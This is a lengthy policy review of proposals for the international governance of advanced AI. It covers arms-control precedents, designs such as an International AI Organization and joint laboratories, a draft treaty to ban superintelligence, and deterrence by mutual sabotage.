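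The Asilomar conference was a more limited success. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that many of them wanted to do and could do. They met at Asilomar, in California, the following February to agree on precautions, and American government guidelines followed quickly, in 1976. The scientists involved were few, mostly depended on public money and did not yet face competition from a large biotechnology industry.

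CERN and the IPCC did not ask anyone to give up a weapon or a product. CERN's founding agreement excludes military work, so its members could share results without arming a rival. CERN's success is good evidence that countries will share an expensive laboratory, but little evidence about whether they would close their own laboratories in favour of a joint one.

At the Pugwash conferences, experts from rival countries talked without representing their governments. Participants are often credited with preparing the way for the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, but officials were negotiating at the same time, and it is hard to tell how much each group contributed.

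Rivals can also share safety technology, such as the locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. Hatz summarises research by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex devices requires close technical work and considerable trust, because each side may expose sensitive information. A simple safety idea is easier to share because the recipient can build its own version. Sharing safety technology reduces the safety tax without requiring anyone to slow down.

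### A selected sample

Historians write about the treaty that saved the ozone layer and the plan that might have prevented the nuclear arms race, but seldom about technologies that nobody tried to control, so a success rate calculated from well-known agreements would be much too high. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2022) calls arms control the exception rather than the rule, and observes that countries need it most when trust between them is lowest.

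Some successes may also be missing from the historical record. CNAS notes that countries sometimes restrain themselves by tacit agreement, which leaves no treaty for historians to study. Governments also choose which agreements to sign, and they are more likely to sign those that require little change from them. If most members of a treaty comply, one reason may be that it required only what they were already willing to do.

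### How far the cases apply to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even though the technologies are very different, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This defence is reasonable but modest, since none of these uses can establish that an institution that worked for uranium would work for AI. The most radical precedent, the Baruch Plan, failed.

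One serious difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that AI is already part of the civilian economy. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma for governments that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. Nuclear planners hoped to solve it by treating reactor fuel, but failed. In this respect, military aircraft between the wars may be a closer parallel to AI than the bomb. Governments could not reliably separate civilian from military aviation, and they agreed on no limits. Separating civilian from military uses of AI would be at least as hard, because the same model can help a company write software and help an army plan an attack.

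A trained model is also much harder to see than a battleship, which takes years to build in an open yard. Somebody can copy a model onto ordinary storage devices in a short time, so in this respect it resembles a germ culture more than a chemical stockpile. But training a frontier model requires large numbers of specialised chips, and Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker suggesting that inspectors could do their job if they concentrated on that hardware.

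Private companies do most AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. This complicates negotiations, because a government may promise more than its companies want to deliver. But private development may also make inspections easier. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspectors threaten a country's security less when they visit civilian sites that contain no military secrets, and the chemical industry has accepted such visits. This advantage shrinks as AI companies take on more military work.

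Speed is a greater difficulty, because AI developers release much more capable systems every year. Scientists warned about the ozone layer 13 years before the Montreal Protocol, and governments discussed a chemical weapons ban for more than two decades before they signed one. Asilomar suggests that a small group can act within months, though the biologists had less money at stake than AI developers do. Military competition over AI may also have no natural stopping point. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while more capable AI may remain useful to an army indefinitely.

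Several of the works in Hatz's review emphasise that there has not yet been an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, so governments do not agree on the danger. This probably makes cooperation harder, but a disaster that everyone recognises does not guarantee cooperation, and countries sometimes cooperate without one. By 1946 everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, yet Stalin still wanted a bomb and many American officials worried too little about an arms race. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol had seen no catastrophe on the ground, but they had measurements of a hole in the ozone layer, which showed that damage was under way, and a remedy they could afford.

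## Proposed international bodies for standards, research and joint development

People who design institutions for AI usually adapt an existing body. The IAEA and CERN are the most famous models. Others are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel; its counterpart for shipping; and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

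In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos reviewed the proposals and sorted them by purpose into seven groups:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies
- doing joint research
- distributing benefits and access

A government gives up almost nothing by joining a scientific panel. Most of the disagreement is about enforcement and joint development, which require governments to give up some control over their own companies or laboratories.

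### Four models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies that could exist separately or together. Its authors included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, companies that these bodies would affect.

| Body | What it would do | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks | IPCC | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
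| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Persuading countries to join, and keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
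| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together for large-scale safety research | CERN | Getting access to companies' models |

The commission would have no power over anyone, but if it were trusted, it might still help by narrowing uncertainty about where the danger begins. Groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments failed when they did not know this. However, Ho and colleagues point out that research on the risks of advanced AI is thin compared with climate science, where a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. Experts nominated by governments would therefore have less established science to rely on under political pressure. Ho and colleagues suspect that a smaller, less formal panel might do better.

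The collaborative would pool money from its members and from development programmes, then contract with AI companies for suitable systems. It could also offer access as a reward to countries that accept safety rules. Ho and colleagues doubt that this form of benefit sharing would be the best way to help poor countries, which often lack the electricity, training and local businesses needed to use an AI system.

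The safety project would need its own compute and engineers. If it succeeded, it would reduce the safety tax for every developer, including those in countries outside the project. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, although Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed design for a standards body. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies. To get a certificate, a country would have to put the international standards into law and show that it could enforce them.

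Trager and colleagues sketch a system of three licences that the standards could require:

- A company would need a licence to develop and deploy any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- The company itself would need a licence to train models on a large scale, which would depend on its security and its record.
- The operator of a large data centre, for example one with more than 1,000 specialised chips, would need a licence too. It would have to account for its chips, refuse to serve unlicensed developers, and report customers who train frontier models.

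Regulators would have to adjust the first threshold as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more companies could afford to train it.

The incentive to join is trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can ban the airlines of those that do not.

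The threat of losing trade with certified countries works only once enough large markets have joined. Suppose a country's AI industry earns $10 billion a year abroad and would save $2 billion by ignoring the standards. If certified countries buy 70 per cent of its exports, it loses $7 billion by staying out, so it joins. If they buy only 15 per cent, it loses $1.5 billion, which is less than it saves, so it does not join.

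Countries also have to carry out the threat of trade restrictions, though each would rather leave the expense to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification. Each member would then have them in its law and would lose its certificate if it repealed them, so enforcement would happen by default. But if one or two large markets left, others might follow.

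Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be part of the United Nations, an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership with companies. They think it could begin without a treaty, perhaps among a small group of countries, and that governments could agree on its structure within six months of a summit. They want its board to include technical experts and civil society groups as well as countries with and without frontier developers. One model is the IAEA, which reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Permanent seats or votes weighted by the size of the economy would also give powerful countries more influence. A country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

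The design would work best against countries that are neither very large nor very advanced in AI. Most countries would probably keep accepting American software even if the United States lost its certificate. Customs officers also cannot easily tell which AI model helped to design a car or write a program. The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. They chose this scope because companies do most of the frontier work and arms control is slow.

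### Chips as the reward

Two other designs rely mainly on access to advanced chips, which are easier to track than software. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. It proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping countries outside the group from undercutting the first two commitments. The third would involve export controls on chips and better protection against theft.

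Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes four linked institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. Each country would regulate large training runs, and an international agency would check that it did so properly. Under a separate agreement, countries without the agency's approval could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would then carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project.

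Belfield expects countries to build these institutions gradually, starting from existing rules and export controls. This is an advantage because each part could be useful even if the next never appeared. But the parts depend on the same few chip suppliers. If China can make enough good chips of its own, neither Belfield's import ban nor O'Keefe's export controls give it much reason to accept the rules.

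### Joint projects

Proposals for joint AI projects differ in how they would affect laboratories outside them. "CERN for AI" can mean anything from a shared safety laboratory to an attempt to build the world's most capable system. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European-led laboratory for trustworthy AI, with different levels of membership and a budget of tens of billions of euros. It could produce good research and give Europe more independence. But American and Chinese companies could carry on as before, so the laboratory might just add another competitor to the race.

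*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body whose members would fund one highly secure laboratory, share the benefits and prohibit all other advanced AI development. Narrow systems, built for particular tasks, would remain legal. If everyone complied, MAGIC would end the race to develop advanced AI, but everyone would have to trust a single organisation with the technology.

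Forethought's MacAskill and Hadshar suggest a less drastic arrangement in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), modelled on the American-led international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries invested in Intelsat roughly in proportion to their use of the network, and their votes depended on their investment. The United States' share began at about 61 per cent and fell as other countries joined.

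Intelsat's founders began work in 1964 under interim agreements and did not settle permanent ones until 1971. An AI project could copy this by starting with a few allies and a simple division of votes. Members would stay because they would get a valuable service and some influence over an American project that might otherwise go ahead without them.

The United States had a strong reason to share control of Intelsat, since an international telephone call requires a ground station at the other end. The United States needs foreign partners less for AI, although Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential to the chip supply. Intelsat is also a poor precedent for cooperation between rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

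Some designs are for middle powers, countries with money and skilled researchers but no leading AI company. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that they pool their resources to build advanced AI together. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes that they jointly pressure anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including the superpowers. A joint laboratory would strengthen middle powers' bargaining position, but if it caught up with the leaders, it would also narrow the gap between competitors, which increases the danger in several of the formal models.

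### Spread, limits or monopoly

In these designs, governments broadly try to stop dangerous AI from spreading, limit it everywhere, or concentrate it in one place. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares the three approaches for AI with military uses. It argues that civilian standards, such as those of the IAIO, help but cannot stop a military race.

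Under **non-proliferation**, a few leading powers keep the technology, agree norms for its use and share some of the benefits with countries that go without it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager call this NPT+, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suits the leading powers because they keep their position and do not have to let inspectors into their laboratories. It is also easier to monitor, because tracking chips across borders is less intrusive than checking what people do with them. But it leaves the leading powers free to race against each other.

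Under **verified mutual limits**, every country, including the leading powers, accepts limits on AI development. In a milder version, states enforce the limits themselves, perhaps with a third party checking compliance. In a stronger version, which Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager call International Verification, an international body has some control over development, for example by requiring its permission for large training runs.

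An international monopoly would give one body control of the most advanced AI, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal committee wanted a UN authority to control dangerous nuclear activities. Inspectors would only have to make sure that nobody else had the means to build such AI, instead of distinguishing permitted training runs from forbidden ones in national data centres.

The history is most discouraging for mutual limits. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology without having a substitute for it. Countries that renounced biological weapons, for example, could rely on nuclear ones. This claim is narrower than Greenwood's, and the better examples of arms control don't contradict it. The INF Treaty destroyed missiles, but both sides kept plenty of others that could do a similar job, whereas advanced AI may have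 no such substitute.

An inspection system also has to detect violations in time. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager say that governments will want to know how long a violation would take to discover, how long the violator would need to gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone could stop it before then. If discovery takes six months and a breakthrough takes four, even a perfect inspection would be too late. Governments will also ask what position they would be in if the agreement collapsed. A limit that held everyone at the same level could leave several rivals close to a breakthrough at once, which is the most dangerous starting position in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

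Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager regard NPT+ as the most feasible of the three, but they say it is too soon to know which would be best. They give the following reasons:

- The danger may or may not level off. If developers learn to make powerful systems safe and gain little by going further, limiting the number of countries with the technology could be enough. If cutting corners always brings an advantage, the leading powers will keep taking risks.
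- Nobody knows whether countries could enjoy the benefits of AI without having the technology itself. If they cannot, they will resent being shut out.
- AI might lead to weapons against which there is no defence. That would make non-proliferation essential under any arrangement.
- Nobody has shown that verification can work well enough, or that great powers would tolerate it.

A fourth possibility is that one country or company could get so far ahead that it gained a monopoly without any negotiation. Waiting for better evidence is therefore risky, because the chance to choose may disappear. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager recommend starting with measures that would help in most cases, such as tracking advanced chips and developing inspection methods. This is sensible advice because it doesn't require Washington and Beijing to agree on a long-term arrangement, though they would still have to agree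 to let their chips be tracked.

### A prohibited model, under two designs

Suppose a member country's regulator discovers that a local company has trained a model the rules prohibit. The table compares the response under the IAIO with that under an International Verification agency. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager only outline the agency, so some of the procedures shown for it are assumptions.

| | IAIO | International Verification agency |
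|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it? | The national regulator, and the IAIO when it reviews the country's enforcement | The agency as well as the regulator, if its monitoring works or the country reports the breach |
| Who decides what to do with the company? | The country's regulator and courts | The agency, within the powers its members have given it |
| What happens to the company? | Penalties, and perhaps the loss of its licence | The agency blocks further large training runs |
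| What happens to the country? | Nothing, if it enforces the rules; otherwise it may lose its certificate and trade | Other governments investigate whether it was involved |

Under the IAIO, the regulator would probably learn of the breach from the data centre, which has to report large training runs. The regulator could punish the company without revealing to anyone abroad how the model works. The country would keep its certificate, which depends on whether it enforces its laws. An honest government would therefore have little reason to hide the breach.

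If the government likes the model and covers up for the company, the IAIO might find out from its audits, a register of chips or another government's checks. If the country lost its certificate, other members' trade laws would take effect, but the government would still have the model. It could also put the company's engineers to work for the army, where anything they built would fall outside the IAIO's authority.

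The verification agency would also cover military work, and should prevent most breaches by refusing permission for training runs. If a company trained a model anyway, perhaps by splitting the work between several small data centres, the monitoring would have failed, and other governments would have to worry about what else the agency had missed. The agency could stop the next run, but if the company's country refused to cooperate, only other countries could force it to. The IAEA can refer a serious breach to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. These include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, so an AI agency with the same procedure could not force either of them to comply.

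Neither body could reliably recover a model once somebody had copied it. The verification agency is better able to act before training finishes, but it needs far more intrusive powers. The IAIO is easier to join because it requires less of its members. It would be a reasonable response to a careless company but a weak one to a government determined to cheat.

### Concentrated power

The most serious objection to a monopoly is that whoever controls it might control everyone else. The organisation's own leaders could seize power, one country could gain control of it from within, or the host country could send in troops. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager accept that these dangers are real, and expect countries in the Global South to be especially reluctant to trust richer ones with such power.

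Proposals for a joint AI laboratory include some possible safeguards. A training run could require digital keys from several governments, so that none could start one alone. The laboratory could be built where any major power could attack it, giving each a crude way to shut it down. An international scientific agency would also have no army with which to impose its will.

The last safeguard is the weakest. An organisation with a very capable AI system might be able to disable other countries' computers or design new weapons, so it would not need much of an army. Shared keys are better, but they protect only against uses that require them. They would not stop somebody who stole the model and ran it on hardware that did not enforce them. A laboratory exposed to attack would deter a takeover only if a government noticed the takeover in time and was willing to bomb a site where its own citizens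 worked.

Supporters of a monopoly can reply that power may become concentrated anyway, and that if one company or country wins the race, nobody else will have a vote. This is a good reply to someone who expects a single winner. But if several developers would otherwise stay close in the race, they might limit each other's power, and merging them would remove that check. An Intelsat-style project with a permanent American majority would reassure American voters more than people in other countries.

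The objection is much weaker against the IAIO, which would own no frontier models. The organization could still abuse its power to grant and withdraw certificates, so Trager and colleagues want safeguards against countries that try to use it for unrelated political ends.

### Slow decisions and closed clubs

International standards usually take years to agree on. Ho and colleagues suggest that a standards body could work with faster expert groups, and that a few countries could deal with urgent risks first. Private bodies can also move quickly. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages internet domain names, works well but faces constant complaints that it lacks legitimate oversight. A small group can agree on rules within months, but it will have more trouble persuading the countries it left out to adopt them.

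China is the most important of these. Its government might see a club of American allies that controlled chips and built frontier AI together as an attempt to win the race. The club's defenders can cite the FATF, which began with the G7 countries and now has 40 members. Ho and colleagues observe that even countries outside the FATF often adopt its standards because they see them as useful. But the FATF is better evidence that a club can attract smaller countries than that it can win over a rival, because no government thought money-laundering rules would decide which country would be dominant this century.

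Chinese proposals put the United Nations at the centre. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also calls for a UN-centred system, with equal access to development and better representation for countries that are behind. Its contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent as well as foreign academics. The paper criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" and questions whether they have stopped AI from spreading.

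This conflicts directly with the designs of Belfield and O'Keefe, and with the optional export controls in the IAIO. Researchers may disagree less than governments do, since Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the World Internet Conference study and co-authored the IAIO proposal. Both documents support common standards and help for poorer countries. A UN body would have the advantage of including everyone, but it would also bring in all its members' disputes.

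Poorer countries complain instead that they might have to follow rules written by the countries whose companies created the danger. Seats on the IAIO's board would give them some influence, and free or cheap monitoring would save them money. Under NPT+, however, they would permanently lack a technology that others had. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager suggest offering them access to AI services instead. As with the Windfall Clause, the value of that promise would depend on whether anyone could make the leading powers keep it.

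### Leaks from shared work

Any body that studies or inspects advanced AI may help spread it. Inspectors could learn how a company trains its models, and hackers could steal the inspectors' notes. Trager and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that some countries used the IAEA to gain technological secrets. They propose keeping foreign inspectors out of the leading companies and having national regulators inspect them instead. This protects secrets, but a suspicious rival then has to trust the regulator.

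A safety laboratory could limit each researcher's access to models. According to Ho and colleagues, people who design tests for dangerous behaviour often only need to send questions to a model and read the answers. Those who study its internal workings need the model itself, but can learn a lot from an older one. Limiting access is harder for the collaborative, because its purpose is to distribute advanced AI. It could exclude countries that seemed likely to misuse the technology, although their restraint may matter most.

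### One body or several

The best membership for an international body depends on its task. A scientific panel benefits from including nearly everyone, while a laboratory with dangerous models needs a short list of trusted members. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare one central organisation with several overlapping ones. A central body has more political weight and avoids duplicated work. It can also stop countries from taking each dispute to whichever organisation favours them. But it may be slow and hard to reform, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract enough members.

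Several bodies can try different approaches, and one can fail without bringing down the rest. But they can also contradict each other or leave gaps that nobody notices. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* concludes that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. This is a strong argument against starting with a single organisation, because nobody yet knows which rules AI will need. The argument is weaker for the most dangerous training runs. At least the limits on those runs would have to be the same everywhere, because developers would otherwise look for the country with the loosest ones.

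## Proposals to limit or halt development, and to deter rivals

Under some proposals, countries would limit or halt AI development without building anything together. Some supporters want governments to agree not to create superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it. Others doubt that governments will agree, and expect a country to hold back only if its rivals threaten to sabotage its projects.

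### A draft treaty against superintelligence

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development until stated conditions are met. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft one as a treaty. A much fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has 15 articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that moved from technical research towards policy in 2023.

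The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. A technical body would do the daily work, but each Council member could veto its decisions. The rules for training would depend on how many arithmetic operations a run uses.

| Training run | Status |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | Legal without approval |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Legal with approval, monitoring and only techniques from an approved list |
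| New model, more than 10²⁴ operations | Illegal |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, more than 10²³ operations | Illegal |

The upper limit, above which training would be banned, is the same figure that Trager and colleagues gave as an example threshold for requiring a licence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed the limit by mid-2025. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

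To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to put every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared site, where inspectors could check how the chips were used. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner who stayed below this threshold could do little harm. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but acknowledge that finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

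A limit on compute alone would not last, because the compute needed to train a system of a given capability keeps falling. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, someone with 16 H100s could, four years from now, need only nine days to train a system that requires 10²⁴ operations today, and could do so without telling an inspector.

The treaty would therefore also restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on training spread across many sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Each government would punish offenders at home. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few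 hundred are critical. The research restrictions are still the hardest part of the treaty to verify because, as they acknowledge, a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

### Enforcing it and ending it

If a country broke the rules, the others would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. That member would need credible evidence that somebody was working towards superintelligence, and it would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries that had never joined could face the same actions.

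The inspection procedure is weakest in the most important cases, those involving the United States or China. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but the Council must approve it unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still use spies, satellites and sanctions, but if those failed, it would have to choose between tolerating the breach and attacking a nuclear power.

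A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A country leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres.

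The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record of solving alignment problems over many years, consensus on methods for aligning superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue the work. They think this could take decades.

Part of the design may already be out of date. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not obviously do much to help build superintelligence, so the treaty could concentrate on training. They warned that once AI could do much of the research on its successors, governments would also have to control how people used models. Judging by the coding agents that Rendall and colleagues describe, this point may be near, so a treaty signed today would probably need more intrusive monitoring than the draft provides.

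Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is ready to sign. They outline a gradual route, starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later the two countries would notify each other of major training runs. These steps are worth taking, but they require so little sacrifice that their success would not show that either government would accept the rest.

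### Other ways to define a ban

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, is the plan of the campaign group ControlAI. It proposes to prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years and use that time to build international oversight and do safety research. It would also ban AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems or that can escape human control, and agents that set themselves open-ended goals.

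Unlike a compute cap, a ban on dangerous abilities does not become obsolete when training gets cheaper. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can establish whether a system could escape. The fixed 20-year term reassures people who fear a permanent ban, but nobody can know now whether it will be long enough.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

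The condition about public support covers objections that a safety test would miss, since people might reasonably refuse a perfectly controllable system that put most of them out of work. The Statement is a demand, not a treaty, so it doesn't specify who would measure scientific agreement or whether the public in every country would have to approve. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the ban, so either could keep it in force indefinitely.

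### Treaties that wait for others

A country that stops alone may achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China halted too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A treaty can be written to take effect only after certain countries have ratified it. Governments can then sign early without being bound by its limits until the others join. This is a legal version of the conditional commitment that Katzke and Futerman discuss, and in a trust dilemma it removes the fear of being the only one to hold back at the start.

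If a treaty takes effect only once every country on a list has ratified it, each of those countries has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries. The United States and China signed it but did not ratify it, and it has never come into force, although the five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the time it opened for signature. An AI treaty with a much shorter list, perhaps only the United States and China, would have a better chance of taking effect and would still cover most frontier developers. The ratification requirement would not help if one of them cheated after ratifying.

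### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that restraint may not require a treaty. A country's rivals have a reason to stop it from building a superintelligent system, because the country would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system and could dominate them if it kept control.

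Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that aggressively seeks dominance through AI faces the threat of sabotage by its rivals, ranging from secretly degrading a training run to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is already easy enough that the leading powers are in this position. They recommend that states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and do not want countries to stop competing in it altogether.

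Mutual assured destruction deters by punishment, since the attacker's own cities would be destroyed, whereas sabotage deters mainly by denial, since the target loses little beyond its project. The threat of sabotage therefore has to be more reliable. Suppose that an attempt at superintelligence costs 10 and success is worth 100. If rivals can only stop the attempt, they need more than a 90 per cent chance of doing so to make it not worthwhile. If they could also inflict damage worth 200 whenever they stopped it, a chance of just over 30 per cent would be enough. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a threat that would be frightening in a nuclear crisis might not deter an AI project.

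The threat also needs a clear red line. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but a data centre that is training a superintelligent system may look much like one that is training a better office assistant. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. A state could therefore cross a rival's red line without knowing it, or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe defining thresholds and watching rival projects as "wicked problems", which need constant adjustment and have no purely technical solution. They propose that governments explain in advance what they would do at each stage of a crisis, and let rivals see more of what happens in their data centres.

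This transparency is difficult to sustain, because a country that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its work. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller considers how a country could avert an attack on its AI projects. It could conceal and harden them, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals reassurance, for example by sharing technology. Concealment and hardening would weaken MAIM directly, because neither side could rely on sabotage to stop the other if both protected their data centres well enough.

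The most serious danger is escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also point out that governments have considered preventive attacks before. In the early 1960s American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had earlier proposed an attack on the Soviet Union. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built the bomb. Scher and colleagues list attacks that did happen, including the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, these attacks are better evidence that powerful states will sabotage weaker ones than that the United States and China would attack each other.

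Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, and cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But they do not rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

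A country that falls behind in AI has more reason to attack a rival if its leaders believe that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon doubts that it could. He argues in the RAND collection that nobody could test a perfect first strike in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off computer networks. If he is right, a country that falls behind can still protect itself and has less reason to attack. Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could be just as dangerous. For now, MAIM is more convincing as a warning about how rivals might behave than as a plan for keeping them safe. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), treats the likelihood of a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, and ways to make one more stable, as questions for further research.

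### Pressure to join an agreement

Threats can also push countries towards a treaty. Under MIRI's draft, members could buy AI chips and run large data centres under supervision, while outsiders could not legally buy chips or chipmaking equipment from members. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country this way, with sanctions for those that still refused. This is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips, but the United States and China would have to agree first, and nobody can apply the same pressure to them.

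Middle powers such as Britain and France could form a coalition and announce which AI projects they would act against, long before anyone started one. An early warning is safer than a threat made during a crisis, and it might change opinion in Washington or Beijing. But these countries rely on American software and, in many cases, American protection. They would need to show that they could carry out the threat, and that the superpowers would be better off joining an agreement than staying out of it.

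In another essay in the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest using commercial pressure for a narrower purpose, to make military AI recognisable. They think AI falls in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control because its military and civilian uses overlap. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that could, for example, require military AI to use distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would join to sell to governments at higher prices and to avoid losing access to markets. The scheme might reduce the risk that one country mistakes another's civilian project for a weapon. It would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a commercial project could be just as dangerous as a military one.

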